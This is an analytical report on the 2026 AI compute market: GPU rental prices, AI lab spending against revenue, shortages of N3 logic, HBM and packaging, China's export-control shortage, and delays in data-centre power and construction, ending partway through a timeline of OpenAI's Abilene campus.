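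Other estimates of the increase are somewhat lower. Epoch AI put it at about 30% for the year by May. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* reports a rise of 20% to 30% since October, based on sources quoted in Chinese media. The estimates differ partly because they cover different prices. SemiAnalysis, for example, also publishes a composite index that combines hourly prices from large clouds, neoclouds and online marketplaces with its own surveys of contract prices. That index may not move in step with one-year contract prices.

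On Ornn, a platform that tracks GPU prices, the price of renting Nvidia's newer B200 reached a record $6.11 an hour on May 30 and then fell in June, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026).

SpaceX, which began renting out parts of its Colossus data centres in 2026, charged the highest prices for capacity. Anthropic agreed in May to pay it $1.25 billion a month, which over a full year would be more than twice Anthropic's 2025 compute bill. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported at the end of November that SpaceX had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

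The last column of this table counts a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e.

| Date | What the tenant rented | Dollars per GPU-hour | Dollars per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | H100, three-year contract (survey) | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| August 2025 | GB200, three-year contract (survey) | 3.30 | 1.32 |
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract (survey) | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract (survey) | 2.35 | 2.35 |
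| 30 May 2026 | B200, Ornn's price (market quote) | 6.11 | 2.44 |
| From October 2026 | Google's SpaceX rental, presumably Blackwell (calculated from the contract) | about 11.50 | about 4.60 |
| Before SpaceX's price cut | Blackwell at SpaceX (reported) | 15.50 | 6.20 |
| Late November 2026 | Blackwell at SpaceX (reported) | about 11 | about 4.40 |

The rows don't form a single price series. SpaceX was offering very large blocks of new chips, already running, to tenants who could leave at fairly short notice, and tenants pay more for both. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what data-centre companies earn under contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million per megawatt a year. Recent three-year contracts at IREN, another neocloud, brought in over $20 million, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7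 million. If those megawatts are IT load running GB200s, the short contracts cost about $3.80 per H100e-hour and the five-year ones between roughly $0.90 and $1.80.

A tenant who wanted compute for only a few months paid two to four times the five-year rate. That fits a severe shortage that few people expected to last. If tenants had thought chips would be just as scarce in 2030, they would have bid up the price of five-year contracts too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some of the long contracts may date from before rents rose, and landlords accept lower rent from long-term tenants partly because a long contract helps them borrow.

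By late November, the rental market fitted the definition of a shortage less well. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that prices were still higher than at the start of the year. Both can be true, since rents could fall for several weeks and still be well above their January level.

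### Computing costs and revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI have both increased their spending on compute very quickly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.8 billion (media reports) | $16.3 billion (media reports) | About $50 billion (company plan) |
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion (media reports) | $6.8 billion (media reports) | $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone (disclosed) |

In 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about $4.5 billion, or 66 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was $2.07 for every dollar spent on compute. Compute was still its largest operating expense, but after paying for it the company had $6 billion left for staff, the cloud companies' cut of sales and everything else.

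The $5.6 billion also includes research and training. If at least half went to those, as in 2025, serving customers cost Anthropic at most $2.8 billion in compute, against revenue of $11.6 billion. The cost could be higher, because Anthropic may have moved chips from research to inference during the spring rush. But even if the whole $5.6 billion had gone to inference, customers as a group would have paid about twice what their use cost in compute.

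OpenAI's finances look weaker, because it was probably spending more than a dollar on compute for each dollar it earned in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in court to the $50 billion figure for compute spending. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was also about $50 billion at the end of November, so its revenue for the whole of 2026 must be lower if it grew during the year.

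### How much of the demand was real

Buyers in a shortage have a reason to order more than they need. A company that expects each supplier to deliver only part of an order may place the same order with several, so total orders exaggerate demand until supply improves and the duplicates disappear. Holding on to idle GPUs for fear of not getting them back also exaggerates demand. SemiAnalysis saw signs of this in the spring, when tenants wouldn't release on-demand machines.

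Evidence of excess orders appeared late in the year. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* used information from GPU brokers to examine whether some developers had overcommitted. Parekh reported that Anthropic had handed back chips about a month after its prospectus disclosed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. These accounts show that some buyers had more capacity than they wanted at the price they were paying, but not how much more. Brokers also see only the part of the market that is trying to resell.

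Other explanations are consistent with real demand. SpaceX was charging far more than the usual rate, so a tenant would sensibly give up that capacity first once cheaper chips arrived. Parekh adds that new American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia could release capacity for others, which would lower rents without any customer using less AI. A server that one start-up sublets to another is still in use. The case that demand was overstated would be much stronger if many GPUs sat idle after rents fell.

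Flat-rate subscriptions inflated demand somewhat, because some heavy users got more compute than their $20 a month could buy and would use less if they had to pay by the token. Anthropic's restrictions on outside tools suggest that it saw this as a real cost. But the subsidy can't explain most of the demand, because Anthropic's customers as a whole paid far more than their compute cost, and many already pay by the token. SemiAnalysis, which analyses AI hardware and so isn't a typical customer, says its own spending on Claude reached an annual rate of $10.95 million, or $30,000 a day. It says the work it did with Claude helped it win business from competitors.

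The most serious doubt is about spending. Phillips reports that token prices plunged in 2026 as cheap open models improved and OpenAI and Anthropic fought a price war. People used many more tokens, but spending growth slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate spending company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest. OpenAI's revenue fits this pattern. The Wall Street Journal's figure of $50 billion was roughly unchanged from two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

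Optimists reply with the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient use of coal would increase the total amount burned. Cheaper tokens have led to more use, but the paradox concerns quantities, and labs need revenue to cover their costs. If the price of a token falls by 60% and customers use twice as many, revenue falls by 20%.

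More tokens don't necessarily require more chips. SemiAnalysis says Blackwell chips now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as Hopper chips did a year earlier. If gains across the industry are anything close to that, the number of tokens could grow far faster than the number of GPUs. Customers who switch to smaller models cut the compute per token further. Lower costs also help the labs, since a token that sells for 60% less can still be profitable if it costs 80% less to produce.

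Two flat months at one company are weak evidence that the whole market is slowing, especially when customers can move to a rival that has just cut its prices. The slowdown among Ramp's heaviest AI users is more worrying for the labs, because those businesses know best what the tools are worth to them and have evidently found ways to do the work for less. If they are typical, the labs will be less able to pay 2026 rents, even with usage still rising.

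## The chip shortage: logic, memory and packaging

Companies designing new AI chips were still short of parts in late November 2026, even as rents for AI chips fell. Those rents depend mostly on machines that already exist. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expects demand for Nvidia's systems to exceed supply at least until early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. The scarcest part was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the rest of 2025, and both memory and N3 logic wafers in 2026.

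### The smallest of three quantities

CoWoS interposers come on 12-inch wafers, as logic dies do, so analysts count packaging capacity in wafers too. Since every accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging, the number a designer can make is the smallest of three quantities:

chips = smallest of (logic wafers × chips per wafer), (HBM ÷ HBM per chip) and (packaging wafers × packages per wafer)

Suppose a designer receives 10,000 logic wafers, 50 million gigabytes of HBM and 15,000 packaging wafers in a month. If each logic wafer makes 20 GPUs, each GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and each packaging wafer holds 14 packages, there is enough logic for 200,000 GPUs, packaging for 210,000 and memory for about 174,000. Memory therefore limits output, and doubling the number of logic wafers would not raise it. A fifth more memory would raise output by only 15%, to 200,000, because logic would then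 be the limit.

Chip designers can partly work around shortages by drawing on stocks, making more of a chip that needs less memory, or outbidding other buyers. Outbidding phone and PC makers gets the AI industry more logic wafers, but it does little to increase the industry's total supply of HBM, because almost all HBM already goes into AI chips.

### How Epoch AI tracked the bottleneck

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It multiplies the number of chips each company sold by the components in each chip, shifts the result back to when the company would have used those components, and divides by the world's supply at that time.

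The shift in time matters because output was growing fast. Epoch AI assumes that the logic wafer comes in 10 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and memory and packaging about eight weeks before. A quarter has 13 weeks, so for chips sold between April and June, Epoch assigns ten-thirteenths of the logic to the January–March quarter. It also adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, including some that could not be sold because of export controls.

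Supply is harder to estimate because the manufacturers don't publish it. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by a wafer price. N3 brought in $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. For HBM, it divides SK Hynix's or Micron's HBM revenue by that company's market share, and checks the total against estimates of the whole market ($18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025). For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' figures for capacity at each year-end.

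The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the share of supply that the four designers used.

| Component | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM (by value) | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Their share of advanced logic was far lower, at about 7% in 2024 and 10% in 2025.

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. Newer chips carry much more memory, which tightened the memory supply. Nvidia's spending on high-bandwidth memory nearly tripled in 2025, to about $24 billion, while the world market doubled, so Nvidia's share of that market rose from 46% to 69%.

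All three HBM makers had effectively sold out by the time Epoch AI published the dataset in May 2026, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. Few would do so if they could get the memory some other way. This is better evidence of a shortage than the 97% share, because HBM has few uses outside AI and AI chip designers would buy nearly all of it even in a glut.

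Epoch AI's annual figures are more reliable than its quarterly ones. The packaging estimates for early 2025 are especially unreliable, because in a large share of the simulations the four designers used more than the entire supply, which is impossible. Some outside evidence supports the method. When the United States restricted sales of the H20 to China, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimate of an H20's production cost gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that others had reported. Epoch AI's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of packaging also match those of the trade site SemiWiki, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch AI's capacity figures came partly from SemiWiki.

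### Why AI's share of logic can be 10% or 60%

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The much lower figure of 10% for 2025 comes from another group, which counts different things.

| Share | Year | AI products counted | Wafers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% (Epoch AI, estimate) | 2025 | Accelerators from four designers | All 3- to 5-nanometre wafers worldwide |
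| Just under 60% (Chiam and colleagues, forecast) | 2026 | Accelerators, their host processors and network chips | N3 only |
| 86% (Chiam and colleagues, forecast) | 2027 | Accelerators, their host processors and network chips | N3 only |

Most AI chips did not use N3 in 2025. Nvidia made its Blackwell GPUs on a version of TSMC's older 5-nanometre process, N5, and Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers together. AI chips moved to N3 in 2026, and Nvidia's Rubin systems need it for the host processor and the network switches as well as the GPU.

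A rough calculation puts the figures on the same basis. At their late-2025 rate, TSMC's N3 lines would make 1.6 million wafers in 2026, and AI would use about 950,000 of them. World supply of N3 and N5 wafers at the same rate would be about 4.3 million, so AI's N3 wafers alone would be 22% of the total. Blackwell still needs N5 wafers, and if accelerators used as many of them as in 2025, somewhat under 400,000, AI's share would be about 30%. AI's use of advanced logic would then have roughly tripled in a year, although part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of chip.

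Epoch AI's own figures for 2025 range from 10% to 12%, mostly because of timing. For the 12% figure, Epoch AI assumed that logic wafers come 16 weeks before shipment instead of 10. The longer lead time matches chips sold in 2025 with wafers from an earlier period, when supply was about 3.4 million a year rather than 3.8 million. Dividing the same number of AI wafers by the smaller supply gives a little over 11%.

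TSMC's N3 output grew more than fivefold, from about 72,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. It still fell short of demand because so many AI designs moved to the process at once. Chiam and colleagues add that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT set off the AI boom. Because fabs take years to build, that delay is still limiting supply.

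In 2025, an AI company that needed more logic could take wafers from phone and PC makers by paying more. If AI has 86% of N3 in 2027, as forecast, only 14% will remain to take. The number of N3 accelerators could then grow only as fast as TSMC adds capacity, until designs move to its next process, N2. This is one reason some analysts expect chips to replace buildings as the main limit in 2027 and 2028.

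The forecast's starting point looks sound, because SemiAnalysis' estimates of TSMC's N3 output in 2025 are within about 13% of Epoch AI's in every quarter. The percentages for 2026 and 2027 are less certain, because they come from SemiAnalysis' model of what each customer will order. They would be too high if AI companies cut their orders, or if phone makers moved to N2 more slowly than planned.

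### How many GPUs a wafer makes

Phone makers are the most obvious source of extra N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues put phone makers' 2026 allocation at 437,000 wafers and estimated how many chips AI designers could make with part of it.

| Phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Or extra TPU v7s | TPU v7s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | 0.1 million | about 5 | 0.3 million | about 14 |
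| 25% | 109,250 | 0.7 million | about 6 | 1.5 million | about 14 |

The two Rubin figures are consistent, since 0.1 million is heavily rounded. But six GPUs per wafer is surprisingly few. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's usable area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer with a 3-millimetre unusable rim has a usable diameter of 294 millimetres. Rubin has two main dies of very roughly 800 square millimetres each, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. About 62 such dies fit on a wafer.

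Some of the 62 dies on a wafer won't work, because a single defect can ruin a die and large dies are more likely to contain one. Epoch AI puts yields on advanced processes at 50% to 85%, so 31 to 53 dies would work, enough for 15 to 26 GPUs. If packaging then spoils 5% of those, a wafer yields 15 to 25 Rubin GPUs, two to four times as many as Chiam and colleagues' figures imply.

A low yield can't plausibly explain the whole gap, because it would have to be about 22%. More likely, Chiam and colleagues divided the wafers among all the N3 chips a Rubin system needs. Each pair of GPUs comes with a Vera processor, and the rack also contains N3 switches and other network chips. If these additional chips together used as much silicon per GPU as one more large die, a wafer with a 50% yield would supply about 10 GPUs. Timing could explain some of the rest. Turning a blank wafer into finished GPUs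 takes months, so wafers that changed hands in mid-2026 might not become GPUs until 2027.

The estimate of how much phone wafers could help depends heavily on the method. If we count only the GPU's own dies, a quarter of those wafers would be enough for 1.6 million to 2.7 million Rubins instead of 0.7 million.

The TPU figures are more plausible because a TPU v7 has two compute dies, so 14 chips per wafer require 28 working dies, a normal number for a large chip. At 2.3 H100e each, 1.5 million TPU v7s would equal about 3.5 million H100e, roughly a tenth of the 33 million H100e that would be sold in 2026 if sales kept growing at their recent rate. Even if phone makers gave up a quarter of their wafers, the shortage would ease only modestly.

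This shift of N3 wafers from phones to AI chips might happen without anyone outbidding the phone makers. Expensive memory is raising the price of phones, and Chiam and colleagues saw signs in March that unit sales would fall by more than 10% instead of growing slightly, which would reduce phone makers' need for N3 wafers. AI chip designers who took those wafers would then have to find enough HBM. They would need about 200 million gigabytes for 0.7 million Rubins, or around 5% of the year's HBM demand.

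### Why memory makers don't simply make more HBM

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. It needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data. The vertical connections through the stack and the circuits for a very wide data link take up part of each HBM die, leaving less room for memory cells.

Stacking also wastes dies, because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 98% chance of surviving, only 78% of the stacks would work. The problem is worse with HBM4, the latest generation, because Nvidia wants it to send about 11 gigabits per second through each pin, and manufacturers struggle to reach that speed with acceptable yields. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to it than Micron. They expected HBM4 to need almost four times the wafer area of ordinary DRAM,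 and its successor to need even more.

HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, which affects what memory makers earn. If ordinary DRAM sells for $4 a gigabyte, HBM must sell for $12 to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and somewhat more to cover stacking. If a shortage raises the price of ordinary DRAM to $8, HBM must sell for $24 to match its revenue per wafer. But HBM is sold under fixed-price contracts, so its price can't rise quickly.

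For years HBM had earned a higher margin than ordinary DRAM, which gave manufacturers a reason to convert lines to it. By March 2026 the margin on ordinary DRAM had nearly matched HBM's or even passed it. Chiam and colleagues concluded that buyers who wanted extra HBM would have to pay more than their contracts specified, and that this would be clearest in negotiations over 2027 prices. Consistent with that prediction, Kress later told investors that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year".

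Higher HBM prices would lead manufacturers to move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but AI companies need both. A Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each of its 36 Vera processors, three times as much per processor as the previous generation. The total is about 55,000 gigabytes, compared with about 21,000 gigabytes of HBM on the rack's 72 GPUs. A manufacturer that shifts too much production to HBM would leave its AI customers short of ordinary DRAM.

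Like TSMC, memory companies have to wait for new cleanrooms before they can make more of both. Cleanrooms are slow to build because they need vibration control and their own supplies of gases and very pure water. Customers have offered to buy lithography machines for SK Hynix, which would remove some of its financial risk but wouldn't shorten the wait by much. Epoch AI reports that the memory bottleneck should last through 2027.

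Weak sales of consumer electronics could free some memory sooner. If shipments fell by a quarter, the wafers released would make enough HBM to meet only about 27% of the year's demand. Chiam and colleagues calculate that the DRAM released would equal nearly 80% of HBM demand, but they count ordinary bits, and HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit. In their central forecast, consumer shipments fall by 10% to 15%. A 10% fall would free wafers for about 11% of HBM demand, and they think memory makers had already planned for a decline of that size.

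Each generation of accelerators needs more memory. Nvidia's move from Blackwell to Rubin increases HBM per GPU by half, and the next version, Rubin Ultra, roughly quadruples it. Demand for HBM won't rise fourfold, since buyers need fewer of the larger chips to do the same work. But because memory per chip is changing so much, the number of accelerators is a poor guide to how much memory the industry will need.

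### Packaging and the parts after it

Packaging had become a smaller problem by 2026. Epoch AI uses estimates of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for CoWoS packaging capacity by the end of 2026, up from 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Chiam and colleagues called packaging capacity tight but easing. TSMC plans packaging and logic production together because it has little reason to build packaging lines for logic wafers it can't make. Some spare packaging capacity would therefore not mean that more chips were on the way.

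Packaging is also easier to buy from companies other than TSMC. Specialist firms such as Amkor and SPIL can do some of the work, and Google and Amazon use EMIB, a competing Intel process, for some of their chips. No other company can yet replace TSMC to the same extent for leading-edge logic.

Nvidia is nevertheless paying for a lot more packaging. According to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), Nvidia signed agreements with Amkor in July and October worth nearly $3 billion, including prepayments for plants in Arizona and South Korea. It is also putting billions of dollars into SPIL's lines in Taiwan, which are due to increase its reserved capacity by mid-2029.

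Other parts could become bottlenecks too. A packaged chip sits on a substrate, a layered board that connects it to the rest of the server. The Taiwanese manufacturer Kinsus plans to expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, with production starting in the second half of 2027 and the full increase due in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia's suppliers also plan to double their chip-testing capacity between 2026 and 2027. Nvidia would probably not reserve substrates for late 2028 if it expected the shortage to end in 2027 and sales to fall.

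### Nvidia's results and its memory orders

Output can keep growing during a shortage. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year before. Data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110%. Rubin systems, which Nvidia had only just begun to ship, accounted for $20 billion of revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). TSMC was therefore already making N3 chips for Nvidia in large volumes.

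Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, plus or minus 3%. It forecasts a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 71% to 72%, down from almost 75% in the October quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Production costs would therefore rise by about 27%, to $37 billion, while revenue would rise by 12%. Memory prices probably account for much of this increase in costs, although a new product such as Rubin often costs more to make at first. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year, so its customers will probably pay for some of the increase.

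For that fiscal year, which ends in early 2028, Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth from about 70% to about 75%. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that management credited both rising demand and more support from suppliers. Revenue for the current year should be about $424 billion, based on three reported quarters and the forecast for the quarter ending in January, so 75% growth would bring next year's revenue to about $740 billion. The five extra percentage points are worth about $21 billion. Some of that could reflect higher prices, but the increase suggests that Nvidia had found more components than it expected a few months earlier.

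Its orders grew even faster than its sales.

| Date | Nvidia's supply commitments |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | $119 billion (disclosed) |
| July 2026 | $279 billion (disclosed) |
| October 2026 | $390 billion (reported from company filings) |

NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the $160 billion jump in supply commitments between April and July mainly to memory. The main suppliers are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, as 정 reported in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (2026). Long-term memory contracts were also the main reason for the increase to $390 billion, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026).

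The $160 billion is more than four times global spending on HBM in 2025, but the two amounts are not directly comparable because the $160 billion covers several years and probably includes a lot of ordinary DRAM. Of the $279 billion that Nvidia had committed by July, $92 billion fell in the rest of its fiscal year, $87 billion in the next, $88 billion in the one ending in early 2029, and the remaining $12 billion later.

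In the short run, these contracts mostly decide who gets the memory. Nvidia's promise to buy memory doesn't increase how much Samsung can produce in 2027, so whatever is reserved for Nvidia is unavailable to AMD or phone makers. Over a longer period, guaranteed orders give memory makers the confidence to build fabs they might otherwise put off for fear of losing a great deal of money if demand collapses before the fabs open.

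The growth in commitments probably overstates the growth in supply. Memory prices rose all year, so part of the increase may reflect higher prices for the same amount of memory. Nvidia also has a reason to reserve more than it expects to need, since running short would leave finished logic dies without memory. Its inventory rose from $31.6 billion to $39.7 billion between July and October. The increase is consistent with the company's explanation that it was preparing for Rubin, but inventory would also rise if customers began taking delivery more slowly.

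### China's separate shortage

Chinese AI companies face a different shortage, which US export controls largely created. The controls keep Huawei from using TSMC's advanced processes, so it relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for its logic dies. The controls have also restricted sales of HBM to China since the end of December 2024.

Chinese buyers rushed to stock up before the memory controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, worth around $1.4 billion. This explains why, in Epoch AI's data, the four American designers left more than a third of the world's HBM to other buyers that quarter, despite the boom. By the next quarter, the other buyers' share had fallen to 15%.

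Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks and the larger 910C uses eight, so seven million stacks would be enough for about 875,000 910Cs. Huawei had sold roughly 950,000 by March 2026, an estimate based on the share that Epoch AI assigns to the Horinger campus. Huawei didn't get all the stacks, and Chinese companies had bought others earlier. Still, the comparison suggests that stockpiled foreign memory could have gone into a large part of China's AI chips for more than a year after the controls began. Once the stockpile runs out, the country's output will depend on how much HBM Chinese manufacturers can make and how much arrives despite the controls.

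The controls eased the shortage for American designers, who could buy the memory that China no longer could. Restrictions on finished chips worsened it, because the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia could not sell in April 2025 had already used up logic, memory and packaging. At the end of 2025 Nvidia was also holding about 700,000 H200s, according to Reuters, most of them probably meant for Chinese customers once the United States approved the sales. The memory in those H200s would have been enough for about 340,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

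Few such chips had reached China by the middle of 2026. Nvidia's shipments there of Hopper chips, such as the H200, brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the July quarter, or under $900 million. If the chips sold for at least $20,000 each, Nvidia shipped fewer than 45,000 GPUs. In its forecast for the January 2027 quarter, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

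Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported on draft US rules that would limit Chinese cloud providers' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. If the rules take effect, those companies will depend more on chips made in China.

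## Building and powering the data centres

Putting up the building is usually the quick part of a data-centre project. The worst delays of 2026 came from waiting for a grid connection, getting permission to generate power on site, or bringing in the gas to do it. OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, probably reached full size about two and a half years after crews began clearing the land. A New Mexico campus that Oracle plans to run for OpenAI had buildings but no power in November.

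### Land, grid connections and permits

A data centre can take more than four years to go from land purchase to operation, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Developers often pursue several sites at once and drop those where they can't get power or permits.

An announcement is therefore weak evidence that a data centre will be built. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but by June satellite images showed no work there. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus in February 2025, with the first 50 MW due by the third quarter of 2026. It broke ground that November and won county approval in April 2026, but it is behind schedule and in June had not started building the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues take a project seriously once it has at least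 two of the following: land, a defined source of power, and permits.

Power is often the hardest of the three to get. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years in 2022 to as much as seven in 2024, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Ohio's biggest utility received so many connection requests that it stopped accepting them. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

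Speculative requests for grid connections lengthen the queues. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the Texas requests as phantom demand. A developer who asks for the same 500 MW in five places adds 2.5 GW to the queue, and each request still needs a study. A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the study and accept supply cuts in some conditions. Speculative filings have slowed since.

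All sites need construction permits, and a site with its own gas plant also needs an air permit. Among the plants discussed here, one that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year counts as a "major" source. Permits for major sources can take years, so developers try to keep potential emissions just below that limit.

### Shell, equipment and racks

A data centre can still be months from operation when its shell is finished. In March 2025 DataOne, which is building a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for the neocloud Nebius, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using precast walls and prefabricated parts. The shell went up very fast, but some suppliers delivered late, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer than building the shell. In September an executive wrote that the building was about to be delivered, but a satellite image from mid-December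 showed crews still installing chillers for half of it. The campus ended the year with about 25 MW running instead of the 100 MW promised. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is still quick for the industry.

The Standard reported in April that transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to one the site can use, can now take up to five years to arrive, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. The bushing for a transformer's tap changer, a small component, has a quoted lead time of three to five years by itself. New factories will not shorten these delays soon. Hitachi Energy, for example, announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

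Large companies still build data centres in under two years because they order equipment before they start construction, and often before they have settled the design. They also pay deposits to hold a place in the queue, and some buy from Chinese manufacturers. A five-year lead time therefore hurts a new developer with little cash much more than it hurts Amazon.

New chips can force changes to a half-built site. Core Scientific, which was converting a campus in Denton, Texas, for CoreWeave, blamed delays on permits, weather, construction problems and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200. It had told investors it would deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, but in late October several buildings at Denton still had no chillers.

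Installing the racks is comparatively fast. Oracle began delivering GB200 racks to Abilene's first building in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the building was fully running by late September with about 50,000 GPUs. That is roughly 700 racks in three months, or eight a day. The last stage is commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling systems before handing the building over. Commissioning took longer than planned in New Jersey, and it doesn't catch every fault.

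### Starting before the grid connection arrives

Many developers now generate their own power "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the utility's connection. The most efficient gas plants use combined-cycle turbines, but the wait for those has grown to as long as seven years, so ordering them is often little faster than waiting for the grid. Developers have bought smaller machines instead. At Abilene, Crusoe chose turbines derived from aircraft engines. At another Stargate site in Texas, Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines to generate 2.58 GW. The New Mexico site is to use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of on-site generation planned or under construction for OpenAI's Stargate sites.

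Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, puts the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical powered shell. Neither figure includes chips. Crusoe's hurry may explain some of the difference, since an OpenAI engineer described its "fail and iterate" approach as far from cheap.

Even so, the extra $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt can be worth paying. The neocloud IREN earns rent of $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt a year on five-year contracts, so the extra cost equals about five to 13 months of rent. Payback takes longer than that, because most of the rent has to cover the chips and the developer must also buy fuel. On-site power therefore makes sense if it saves several years, but probably not if it saves only a few months.

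Gas plants also bring risks that a grid customer mostly avoids. The developer has to secure an air permit and a fuel supply, and keep the power steady while the load from thousands of chips rises and falls together. Nebius's partner in New Jersey has secured 400 MW of ship engines but has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for them. Before the AI boom, Bloom Energy's fuel cells had generally powered sites of a few megawatts.

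Few sites depend on gas alone. Of the data centres due to open in 2026, only 3% planned to rely entirely on power generated on site and more than half planned to use the grid, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Many of the largest will use both grid and on-site power. Companies are also finding other ways to get power sooner. Meta is paying the utility Entergy to build and run a dedicated power plant, and Oracle is supplying batteries to the utility DTE. Some developers buy land that already has a connection, and xAI put Colossus 1 in an existing warehouse.

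### Abilene: from cleared land to 824 megawatts

Abilene has eight buildings, each with an IT load of about 103 MW. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026.

| Date | Stage | Total IT load running | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 | Estimate |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 operational | 103 MW | Estimate |
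| 24 December 2025 | Building 2 operational | 206 MW | Estimate |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 operational | 412 MW | Estimate |
| 10 September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 delivered by this date | 618 MW | Disclosed by Oracle |
| 1 November 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 operational | 824 MW | Estimate |

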